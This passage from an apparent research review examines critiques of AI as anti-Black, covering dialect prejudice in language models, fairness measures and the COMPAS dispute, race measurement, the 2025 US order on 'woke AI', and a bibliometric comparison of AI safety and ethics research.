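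This is weaker evidence than it seems against a theory that blames everything on anti-Blackness, because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which two native speakers then checked. The formal Nigerian sentences were even easier for the models to predict than the American ones, which were translations of tweets. The models may have responded to polished English without identifying the speaker as Nigerian. Repeating the test with prompts that state the speaker's nationality and race would show whether the advantage remains.

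### Can anyone test the deepest claim?

Dancy and Saucier argue that anti-Blackness structures "practices of knowing, thinking, and modeling" as well as outcomes. In their account, people need an idea of natural human intelligence before they can call an intelligence artificial. That idea comes from Man, which depends on Blackness as its opposite. If they are right, an AI project starts from anti-Blackness even if it never uses data about a Black person.

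An obvious objection is that this claim fits any outcome. If a camera fails to recognise a Black woman, that is anti-Blackness, and if it recognises her perfectly, she is still "un-visible". Smith and colleagues reason in a similar way. They attribute to anti-Blackness both the disagreement between researchers and journalists about causes and the two groups' shared attention to stereotypes and other harmful portrayals (62 of the papers and 12 of the media sources). They say openly that they began with the conviction that anti-Blackness is a structural condition, and that this shaped how they coded the texts. The coding therefore can't count as independent support for the conviction.

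A defender can reply that anti-Blackness is an interpretive framework, not a hypothesis. Historians judge the idea that capitalism shaped the modern family by whether it explains details that other accounts don't and leads them to evidence they would otherwise have missed, not by running an experiment. The framework has some success by this standard. It led Smith and colleagues to ask how many of the 91 papers treated Black participants as sources of knowledge instead of subjects of study, and they found three, a count that an audit of error rates would not have produced.

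An interpretation can still be poor, and critics have to be willing to notice details that don't fit. Smith and colleagues say that none of their media sources centred on Black leadership in AI. Yet two of those sources, both from the magazine *Black Enterprise*, cover Amazon's AI programmes for Black entrepreneurs and the Black investor Robert F. Smith's support for AI teaching at historically Black colleges. Whether these articles centre on Black leadership is debatable, but Smith and colleagues should have discussed them further instead of only mentioning them as outliers.

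The reply also limits what critics can do with the framework, because an interpretation doesn't show which repairs will fail. If a critic tells a hospital that a new target is pointless, she is making a prediction, and Obermeyer's results count against it. If she says only that the cost gap belongs to a long history of neglect, the hospital can agree with her and still change the target.

### What would count against it

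Prejudice against dialects not associated with Black people counts against the view that anti-Blackness is the only source of dialect prejudice. Kondapally and colleagues cite work by Bui and others, who found that language models attach more negative traits to speakers of some German dialects than to speakers of standard German. A general bias against low-status speech would explain that. But Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard text could not adequately account for their results on African American English. So African American English seems to face a more specific prejudice as well.

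A training experiment could test how much of that the data explains. Researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary web text and the other on text without parodies and stereotypes of Black speakers but with plenty of ordinary writing in the dialect. If the second model treated both dialects alike, the dataset would be enough to explain the prejudice, without any claim about AI as such. If the prejudice survived, critics would have a better case that it has a source beyond the dataset, although the researchers might also have missed some of the stereotypes.

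Testing the prediction that harm will move elsewhere would take a longer study. Researchers could compare hospitals that changed the target with hospitals that kept the old one, and follow their patients for several years. The prediction would fail if more Black patients joined the programme and became healthier, and no new gap opened elsewhere, such as in waiting times or referrals. Critics would have to specify in advance where to look, because anyone who searches a whole hospital for a racial gap afterwards will almost certainly find one.

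The claim about AI as such is harder to test, because it covers a chess program as much as a police camera, and a chess program's moves can't show anti-Blackness. A critic can say that the anti-Blackness lies in the idea of intelligence behind the program. Historians could check that claim in the proposals, lectures and letters of the field's founders. It would be hard to defend if the founders worked out what they meant by intelligence by comparing humans with animals, children and calculating machines, and if race played no part even in the older theories they borrowed from.

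## How have technical AI ethics researchers used the critique, and why do some resist it?

Technical AI ethics researchers have used the critique mainly as advice on how to measure race and where to look for the causes of unfair results. Few of them write about anti-Blackness or study Black communities by name. Those who resist the critique usually accept that racism is widespread, but think auditing and repairing software is the quickest way to reduce its effects. The US government has also resisted the critique since July 2025, because it treats critical race theory as an ideology that distorts chatbots.

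### What a fairness measure counts

Fairness measures compare how a classifier treats different groups. Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, means that it selects the same share of each group. Equal error rates, or equality of odds, means that it makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. In parole software, a false positive is a person marked as high risk who is never arrested again, and a false negative is a person marked as low risk who is arrested again.

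In an invented example, the police rearrest 40 of the 100 prisoners released from Group A and 20 of the 100 released from Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk, rearrested | 32 | 16 |
| Marked high risk, not rearrested | 12 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 44 of 100 (44%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| False positive rate | 12 of 60 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 8 of 40 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
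| Share of high-risk prisoners rearrested | 32 of 44 (73%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

This software has equal error rates across groups but unequal selection rates, and no useful program can make both equal while the groups' rearrest rates differ. The software marks 80 per cent of the people whom the police will rearrest and 20 per cent of the others. If p is a group's rearrest rate, it marks 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p of that group, so the group with the higher rearrest rate always has the higher selection rate. If the error rates stay equal, the selection rates can match only if the software marks people who will be rearrested as often as people who won't, and then its scores can't help the parole board distinguish between them.

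The last row of the table gives a third measure, what a high-risk mark means in each group, which is central to the field's best-known dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant much the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true, because Black defendants in the data had a higher rearrest rate.

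All of these measures treat race as a fixed attribute. To calculate them, a researcher needs data that assigns each person one race, and must treat those labels as correct. Swapping the groups' names doesn't change the result, so neither group's history affects it.

### Race as something institutions produce

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Hanna, Denton and two other Google researchers object to both of these features. They draw on critical race theory and sociology to argue that race is a relation between people that censuses, courts and police forces help to produce, not a trait like height.

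Hanna and colleagues show how little anyone knew about the race column in the COMPAS data. Broward County, Florida, where the data came from, used categories much like those of the US census but counted "Hispanic" as a race, so a Black Hispanic defendant had to be recorded as one or the other. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, told the researchers that he did not know how the county chose between the two. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that a person's recorded race can change between records in a single jurisdiction.

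The race recorded in a dataset can also depend on the outcome a researcher wants to study. Hanna and colleagues cite work by sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that people may describe their race differently after losing a job or going to prison. A researcher comparing imprisonment by race would then be using racial data that imprisonment had already affected.

Hanna and colleagues recommend choosing a measure of race that fits the question, and adapt a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth.

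| Aspect of race | How researchers record it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An open question | Voting, friendships |
| Self-classification | A box on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | Asking what race others take someone to be | Experiences of discrimination |
| Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, tests of face analysis |

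A study of predictive policing that followed this advice would begin with the police records. Hanna and colleagues give the example of research by Rashida Richardson and others on 13 American jurisdictions. In nine of them, the software had taken in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Richardson's team found this without comparing the software's results by race. If researchers later made that comparison, they would use observed race, because officers act on the race they think they see, and would report who had observed it. Before deciding what to measure, they would also ask residents what harm they had experienced.

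Medicine has gone through a similar change. Doctors long used formulas that expected lower lung function from Black patients, so a reading that suggested disease in a white patient could pass as normal in a Black one. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) describes how medical societies have reconsidered using race in these formulas, and finds a disconnect between the medical literature on the subject and research on algorithmic fairness.

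Some researchers had already tried to avoid official categories. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) describe a dilemma: systems help preserve an unfair ranking if they use racial categories, but reproduce the inequality in their data if they ignore them. They propose letting software find groups of people who live segregated lives and using those groups in place of race. Hanna and colleagues reply that people would soon read the new groups as races, as customers of ancestry-testing companies do with genetic results. Segregated housing is also only one of the ways race matters, and may be a poor guide to what happens in court.

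Hanna and colleagues do not want researchers to stop measuring race, and even crude racial data can be very useful. If clerks in Broward County misrecorded race at random, they mixed the two groups together, and the real gap in error rates was larger than the one ProPublica found. Only a more systematic mistake could have created a gap where none existed. The advice from Hanna and colleagues is therefore most useful where the outcome could affect how a person's race is recorded, as with prison records, and less urgent where an audit finds a very large gap. Following it also takes time and money, since few organisations hold more than one record of anyone's race.

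### How far the critique has spread

Most early guidelines on AI ethics hardly discussed racism. Dancy and Saucier re-read 64 documents that a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had cited on justice, fairness and equity. Six did not mention bias, 31 mentioned bias but said nothing notable about race, and 18 mentioned race without discussing it. The other nine, or 14 per cent, discussed racism at least briefly, but none of the 64 discussed anti-Blackness.

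The 14 per cent figure is more revealing than the zero. "Anti-Blackness" is a specialist term, and a document could condemn discrimination against Black people without using it. The survey was also worldwide, and guidelines written for Japan, for example, might reasonably give more space to other kinds of discrimination. But Dancy and Saucier counted every document that did more than list race alongside gender and ethnicity, and 55 of the 64 did not.

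Research papers did somewhat better. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, including Dancy, examined 526 papers from 2018 to 2021 at the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion. They labelled a paper "concrete" if it dealt with real applications or particular people, and "abstract" if it relied on hypothetical cases or treated fairness mainly as mathematics. They also recorded how seriously it took unequal harm and whether it named the people harmed. Two people independently labelled 91 per cent of the papers, and their agreement scored at least 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

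Across the four years, 40 per cent of the papers did not mention effects on any person or group, and another 31 per cent mentioned unequal harm only in passing. The share that took unequal harm seriously rose from 12 per cent in 2018 to 37 per cent in 2021. The two conferences moved in different directions, as the table shows.

| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete papers at AIES | 38% | 64% |
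| Concrete papers at FAccT | 56% | 54% |
| AIES papers mentioning no effect on people | 70% | 34% |
| FAccT papers mentioning no effect on people | 12% | 22% |

All of the improvement on these two measures came from AIES. FAccT published only about 16 papers in 2018, so its changes mean little, but its papers did not become more concrete as it grew. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) cites another four-year analysis of FAccT, which found that quantitative work on fairness was crowding out discussion of policy.

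Birhane and colleagues also looked at how researchers used the COMPAS data. In many papers, the researchers treated it as a convenient test for a new fairness method. They rarely asked what "reoffending" means where the police watch some people more closely than others, or whether better predictions would help the people on trial.

The labels depend on the researchers' values as well as on the papers. Birhane and colleagues rated one paper "inadequate" although its authors had worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office to prepare social services for people likely to be arrested again. They thought it gave too little attention to how those people would experience the system. Another reader might call it a humane use of prediction. The labellers agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same standard, but a reader can still reject that standard. Abstract papers are also not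 always evasive. A proof that two fairness measures conflict doesn't mention any particular people, but it can help a defendant's lawyer challenge a company that boasts of meeting one of the measures.

Silva's more recent count suggests that interest in race has grown only as fast as the field. At ten conferences, the number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but their share of ethics research stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Only 77 of 4,226 ethics papers (1.8 per cent) named Black or African-diaspora communities in the title or abstract, although many of the papers were about subjects such as privacy and copyright, where there may be no reason to name a race. Even if all 77 were among the 1,778 papers that Silva classed as work on fairness and discrimination, they would make up only 4 per cent of that group.

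### The case for repairing the software

By 2019 the disagreement had become public. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) contrasted people who wanted to fix biased systems with people who wanted to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions. Fixing the systems was the orthodox position, and most large technology companies agreed with it.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has studied discrimination by people and by software. In a 2004 study, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés, half of them with distinctively Black names. Those with white names received 50 per cent more calls for interview. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, recalls that the work took months and resembled a covert operation. The result did not show which firms were at fault, and nobody had an easy way to change the managers' minds. When he and others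 audited the hospital software that used cost to measure illness, they could test what it would do with hundreds of thousands of patients, and the manufacturer helped correct it.

Mullainathan compares the two cases with a family photograph from his childhood. His family had recently moved from India to Los Angeles, and their faces were barely visible in the picture because manufacturers had calibrated the equipment for white skin. He thinks such a camera is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. He adds in Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about how people make decisions now.

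*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a legal argument. A rejected job applicant who sues has to show why a manager chose someone else, and the manager may lie or not know. If software made the choice, a court could examine the data and the target its developers used, then rerun the software with one fact about the applicant changed. The court could work out whether a gap between groups came from the target, the data, the rule for choosing, or disadvantages that existed before anyone applied.

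Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that software sometimes has to use race to treat people fairly. Suppose teachers writing college references rate Black students 7 out of 10 and equally able white students 8. A program that cannot use race will treat every 7 alike, but one that can may learn from later grades that a Black student with a 7 does as well as a white student with an 8, and correct for the teachers' bias.

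The gains could be large. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on New York courts in which an algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. An estimate from past cases suggests that the city could in principle have jailed 42 per cent fewer people before trial with no more crime. Nine in ten of the city's jail inmates were Black or Hispanic. The reduction would be smaller in practice if judges ignored the software.

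Kleinberg and colleagues' optimism depends on rules requiring companies to keep their training data and records and open them to examination. Without such rules, they argue, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the United States did not have the necessary regulation, and that better algorithms would not remove the country's deep structural bias.

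Engineers can fairly complain that structural critique often gives them nothing to implement. Dancy and Saucier suggest asking how the building blocks of a system might be implicitly anti-Black, but a team could discuss that question at length without learning what would count as a good answer. Some of their other questions are more practical, such as whom the system will affect and how anti-Black policies have affected those people before. Hanna and colleagues' advice is even easier to follow, since any team can write down who assigned the racial categories in its data and why.

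The critics also depend on measurement. Without the error rates in *Gender Shades* and the patient records in the hospital study, companies could have dismissed both problems as anecdotal. Birhane and colleagues made their own case by labelling and counting papers.

### What an audit can miss

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) uses the example of a judge who refuses parole to every prisoner to show that comparing groups is not enough. The judge passes both of the main fairness measures by rejecting everyone in each group, whether or not they would have stayed out of trouble. But each prisoner had a right to a decision based on his own case, whatever happened to the others.

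Fazelpour and Lipton, a philosopher and a computer scientist, think that fairness researchers repeat a mistake from political philosophy. The researchers imagine a perfectly fair world in which groups have equal rates, then adjust the software until the real rates match. This treats every gap as the same kind of problem. In American universities, Asian students are statistically overrepresented relative to white students despite a history of discrimination, while Black students are underrepresented because of one. Both gaps violate equal selection rates, but a university that responded to them in the same way would ignore how they arose.

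Closing a gap without asking about its cause can even hurt the people it should help. Lipton and others used data on applicants to a computer science programme to test methods that equalise selection rates without letting the software use gender. The software could not favour women directly, so it favoured applicants in subjects that many women choose, such as human-computer interaction. This equalised the selection rates and helped men who applied in those subjects, but it made it harder for women to enter the fields with the fewest women, such as machine learning.

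A fairness score can also protect the company that reports it. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring-software company Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on equal selection rates. Fortune (2019) reported on a review of 19 such vendors, including Pymetrics. The review's lead researcher, Manish Raghavan, said that recommending more people from a group doesn't guarantee that the software recommends the right people.

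Birhane and colleagues take up a more general criticism that the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and others made in 2019. Programmers are trained to abstract, which means describing part of a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness depends on what is ignored, and they list five traps that result from leaving it out. In what they call the framing trap, researchers check whether a risk score is fair but not how the judge uses it. If the judge follows high scores for Black defendants and overrides them for white ones, the sentences will be unfair even if the scores are fair.

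Defenders of repair can answer much of this. Kleinberg and colleagues also want to know what causes a gap, and they point out that records would show each case in which a person overrode the software. The hospital study suggests that the two sides have much in common. The software would have passed an audit of its cost forecasts alone. The researchers found the problem by asking why equally sick patients cost different amounts, the kind of question Fazelpour and Lipton want fairness researchers to ask.

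The remaining disagreement is largely about responsibility. If a college's software gives Black applicants lower scores because their schools had less money, Kleinberg and colleagues would trace the gap to disadvantages outside the college's decision. They leave the law and the college to decide what to do about it. Fazelpour and Lipton think that deciding what to do is the hard part, and that no fairness measure can settle it. They don't offer a procedure either. They say that people will have to study each case and use their judgement, so the engineers' complaint is still partly justified.

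Birhane and colleagues argue that people who keep improving such algorithms help to maintain a punitive system. The writer J. Khadijah Abdurahman, whom Hanna and colleagues quote, rejects putting people in cages at all. But if courts could use software to send home 42 per cent of the people awaiting trial in New York's jails, most of them Black or Hispanic, refusing it would seriously harm them. To justify that harm, critics would need evidence that courts with better software go on to jail more people, or become harder to reform.

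### Critical race theory and the order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the chatbots and other large language models that federal agencies buy. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a "pervasive and destructive" ideology. It defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by race. The definition also covers incorporating "concepts like critical race theory", unconscious bias, intersectionality (the study of how race, gender and other categories combine) and systemic racism.

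The order sets two conditions for these purchases. A model must be truthful, which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. It must also be neutral, and its developers may not deliberately build in "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The rules don't apply to models sold to the public. A model may still discuss critical race theory, because the rules allow ideological judgements that the user has asked for or can readily see. At the signing, Trump described the aim more bluntly: "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025).

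Officials took more than a year to turn the order into contract terms. A senior White House official first told reporters that DEI was its main target but gave few details about how the government would screen for it, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025). The White House budget office then issued guidance for agencies, and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, drafted a contract clause. The draft would require companies to show that their models complied and let the government test them, or risk losing the contract, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media) reported in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

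The agency issued its clause around the end of September 2026. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found that some people who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how it would work. In October the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two conditions, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

Supporters can point to real failures. The order describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers because its developers had trained it to put diversity before accuracy. A government that relies on software for information has good reason to refuse such a product. Supporters also have evidence of a political lean. The Washington Post tested chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues. According to 商傳媒's summary of the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments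 on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43 per cent of the time, gave both sides 47 per cent of the time, and never gave only the right-leaning view.

The false pictures are a poor argument against critical race theory, though. A picture of Black Founding Fathers hides that the founders shut Black people out of government, a kind of exclusion critical race theorists have written about for decades. Hanna and colleagues criticise fairness methods for treating racial groups as interchangeable, and the image generator made the same mistake. A rule requiring accuracy would have dealt with the pictures without listing suspect ideas.

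That list could also make the two conditions conflict. An official might ask a chatbot why the hospital software had underestimated how ill Black patients were. An accurate answer would mention unequal access to care and doctors' prejudice, which many people would call systemic racism and unconscious bias. The order does not explicitly forbid such an answer, but a cautious company might train its model to avoid it. Repairs that use race to correct for biased references could also come under suspicion, since the order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race. The order could therefore obstruct both the technical repairs that Mullainathan and Kleinberg favour and the critique they resist.

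Software companies object on more practical grounds. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, told the General Services Administration that the draft clause relied on vague standards. It said that language models produce probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and it asked that the clause require "commercially reasonable efforts". The vagueness matters more because, under the order, a company that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach in time must pay for the removal of its model.

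Trump has also used the word "woke" loosely. He called Anthropic a radical left, woke company after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, a dispute unrelated to racial theory. For a time he ordered agencies to stop using its technology, but he later said he no longer considered the company a security threat.

Experts who spoke to Route Fifty worried about effects beyond government. A company that sells one model to everyone may find it cheaper to change that model than to build a separate version for federal agencies. Researchers could test this by asking public chatbots released before and after the contract clause the same questions about segregation, policing and health, then having historians and doctors judge the answers without knowing which version gave them.

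## Does AI safety research leave out harm to Black people?

Published AI safety research almost never mentions Black people. Silva and Oduro examined 2,182 safety papers from ten leading conferences and found none that named a Black community in its title or abstract. They conclude that safety researchers protect Wynter's Man and mistake this for protecting humanity. A simpler explanation is that people who study racial harm call their work ethics, and safety researchers leave the subject to them. Most of the counts fit both explanations.

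### Three expectations from Wynter

Silva and Oduro drew three expectations from Wynter's account of overrepresentation, and stated what would refute each.

| Expectation | What would refute it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety research grows | Race-focused papers increase at machine learning and language technology conferences alongside safety papers | Three ethics conferences, with 2.5% of all papers, published 55% of the 254 race-focused ones |
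| Safety researchers rely on measurements of models | Safety papers use evidence from participants, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics papers | About 1% or fewer of safety papers use each kind, against 5 to 10% of ethics papers |
| Researchers describe racial harm as bias, even when a safety measure causes it | Papers on racial harm describe it as a safety problem | 3 of the 254 papers do |

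This improves on the claim that anti-Blackness structures all of AI, which seemed to fit any outcome. Safety research also grew from 34 papers (0.5 per cent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025, when it overtook ethics research.

The evidence for the first expectation is incomplete. Checking it requires yearly counts for the machine learning and language technology conferences, but Silva and Oduro give yearly counts only for all the conferences together, and counts by conference only for all six years together. Across all the conferences, race-focused ethics papers roughly quadrupled, and their share of all papers rose from about 0.24 to 0.34 per cent. The language conferences published a third of the race-focused papers but only 21 per cent of all papers, so they don't seem to have excluded the subject. The four machine learning conferences published 30 race-focused papers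 out of almost 53,000.

The second expectation holds clearly, as this table of methods and evidence shows.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Examine the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Use evidence from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva and Oduro also claim, only partly correctly, that researchers document harm to Black communities with exactly the evidence that safety papers lack. Of the 77 ethics papers that name Black communities, 21 per cent used evidence from participants, 19 per cent from deployed systems and 14 per cent from audits, so at least 46 per cent used none of the three.

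### Sorting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro had too many papers to read, so they used language models to classify them by title and abstract. One model sorted all 69,290 papers into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second model rated how central ethics or safety was to each of the 8,374 papers sorted into those two categories, and dropped those where it was peripheral, which left 6,408. It also recorded whether each abstract mentioned race or harm to people, and in what words.

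A second model, from another family, labelled samples of the papers to check the first model's labels. The two models agreed almost perfectly on whether an abstract named Black communities, but much less well on whether ethics or safety was central to a paper. They gave the same answer to the second question 85 per cent of the time, but most papers pass this test, so two models that answered yes for nearly every paper would often agree by chance.

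A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Kappa for this label was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72 per cent agreement, since (85 − 72) ÷ (100 − 72) = 0.46. Another statistic, less sensitive to lopsided labels, gave 0.79. A co-author, who is not a neutral judge, also reviewed the 34 disagreements on this label and sided with the study's own model in 29.

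The weak label removed 990 of the 3,172 safety candidates, and these could include papers on racial bias that treated safety as a side issue. Removing them can't plausibly account for the growth of safety research, which also appears in the unfiltered counts.

Relying on abstracts is a bigger limitation. A team might test a chatbot for both racist answers and bomb recipes but mention only "harmful outputs" in the abstract. Such tests are most likely to be in the 91 safety papers that evaluate harm and trustworthiness, none of which made race a substantial topic in its abstract. Someone could read all 91 in full within a few weeks.

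### What the definitions decide

Silva and Oduro told the models to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They acknowledge that this rule makes their result "partly true by construction", so they rely on three measures that they say do not depend on the classification: how often safety papers mention race, what words researchers use for racial harm, and where researchers publish work on it.

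The first measure does depend on how papers are classified. Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them merely as a feature of a dataset, but the classification rule had already put many papers likely to mention race in other categories. The count is therefore weak evidence about how much attention safety researchers give to race.

The words are better evidence because the model recorded them separately from the class. However, its instructions included each paper's assigned class, which may have influenced what it recorded. "Bias" and "fairness" also count as ethics vocabulary, so any paper that describes discrimination in the usual terms will seem to place it outside safety. Only the place of publication is fully independent of the line between safety and ethics, and papers on racial fairness can be expected to go to a conference with "Fairness" in its name.

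A different definition of safety would change the set of papers a great deal. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader one that includes robustness and explainability. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27 per cent under safety and 10 per cent, or about 180 papers, under ethics. Counting how many of those 180 name Black communities would show whether the count stays at zero under a broader definition.

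The finding that 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, also depends on what counted as such harm. A mention of "harmful content" or catastrophic risk was not enough on its own. An abstract about stopping an engineered plague could therefore count as not mentioning harm to people.

### Two groups of researchers

Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in AI safety and ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, then linked authors who had written together. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if authors had paired up at random.

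The 83.1 per cent seems to leave out half the researchers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' stay within their field. For each collaboration across the divide, that makes 73.5 ÷ 26.5 = 2.77 within safety and 68.2 ÷ 31.8 = 2.14 within ethics. Together these give 4.91 ÷ 5.91, or 83.1 per cent, with no room for authors who had worked on both subjects. Such authors made up 51 per cent of the 4,564 in the network. (A single keyword from the other field could put someone in this group, so fewer of them may really work on both.)

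Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general. Their evidence that the fields are far apart is more convincing. Five or fewer co-author links connect a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling.

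There is a divide, though it is less sharp than the headline suggests, and it could produce much of what Silva and Oduro found even if no one valued Black lives less. Researchers who study discrimination would interview the people affected, call the harm "bias" and publish at ethics conferences, while those who study attacks on models would test models.

Checking whether safety abstracts name other groups would help separate the two explanations. If they often name children, women or old people but never Black people, a division of labour cannot explain the gap. If they name no group at all, they aren't leaving out Black people in particular. Silva and Oduro recorded which communities a paper named only if the paper focused on race, so their counts can't settle this. Another comparison is with the 949 ethics papers in their data about privacy, a technical problem that affects everyone. If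 those papers hardly ever name Black communities either, safety research is not unusual.

Conference abstracts are also a poor guide to what safety researchers care about, because much of the field's work appears in company reports, preprints and workshops, which Silva and Oduro left out. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers cover control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Just one covers biological risk, but that doesn't mean the field is indifferent to biological weapons.

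The division of labour is a bad excuse when safety measures themselves cause the harm. Silva and Oduro list papers from 2020 to 2025 which found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also found that human feedback hid dialect prejudice without removing it. Just as a drug company can't leave the side effects of its pills to another profession, the builders of a filter should know whom it silences. Several of these papers appeared at conferences where safety researchers also publish, so those researchers could easily have come across the findings.

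Silva and Oduro go further and say that whether a harm is called catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They did not measure severity. An experiment could test their claim by describing the same deadly failure of a medical chatbot to two groups of safety researchers, with the victims in Lagos for one group and Oslo for the other, and asking whether it falls within their field.

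### Eugenics and the idea of intelligence

Silva and Oduro do not think the omission is an accident. They cite a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task, to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

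The acronym TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping sets of ideas. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope new kinds of minds will spread through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

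The historical link starts with transhumanism. Globaia dates the word to 1957, when it was used by the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres describe transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics, which relies on new technology instead of controlled breeding. They argue that the other movements share its founders, members and ideals. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they think racist and other discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

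In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres also cites an email from the 1990s in which Bostrom endorsed a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to establish AI safety as a field, apologised for the email in 2023. The email is a reason to read his writing on intelligence with care, but it doesn't show what thousands of later researchers believe.

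Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, gives a longer history that does not depend on the seven movements. It starts with Aristotle's idea that people who lack reason are natural slaves, which Europeans revived to justify their colonies. In the nineteenth century, scientists tried to prove this ranking of people by measuring skulls, but failed. Francis Galton, who coined "eugenics", then tried to show that mental ability was inherited and that it explained who succeeded in life.

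The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, to find children who needed extra teaching. American psychologists who supported eugenics adapted it to rank everyone. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. In 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to place "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom, and his work contributed to segregation and stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of racial difference was baseless.

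Cave thinks this history still affects how people talk about AI. People whose culture has taught for centuries that the clever are natural masters will easily imagine clever machines enslaving them. Well-off white men, whom the ranking put on top, have the most to lose, which might explain why they have been the most vocal about superintelligence. One could test this by asking whether people the ranking placed lower worry less about it. The answer would help explain who is afraid, though it wouldn't show whether the danger is real.

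In "The Whiteness of AI", Cave and Kanta Dihal use a similar argument to explain why people mostly picture intelligent machines as white. Their examples are humanoid robots, the voices of digital assistants, stock photographs and films. They also argue that white robot servants let viewers enjoy a fantasy of leisure without thinking about the people of colour who have usually done such work. A robot's casing may be white for reasons unrelated to race, as with many kitchen appliances, but that doesn't explain the faces and voices.

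### Does the ancestry matter?

A view can have a bad origin and still be true. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, argues jokingly that if a eugenicist great-great-grandfather were enough to discredit a person's ideas, its author would count as a eugenicist too. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure discrimination. Cave himself says that the history does not discredit all intelligence testing, and he doesn't want people to give up the word "intelligence".

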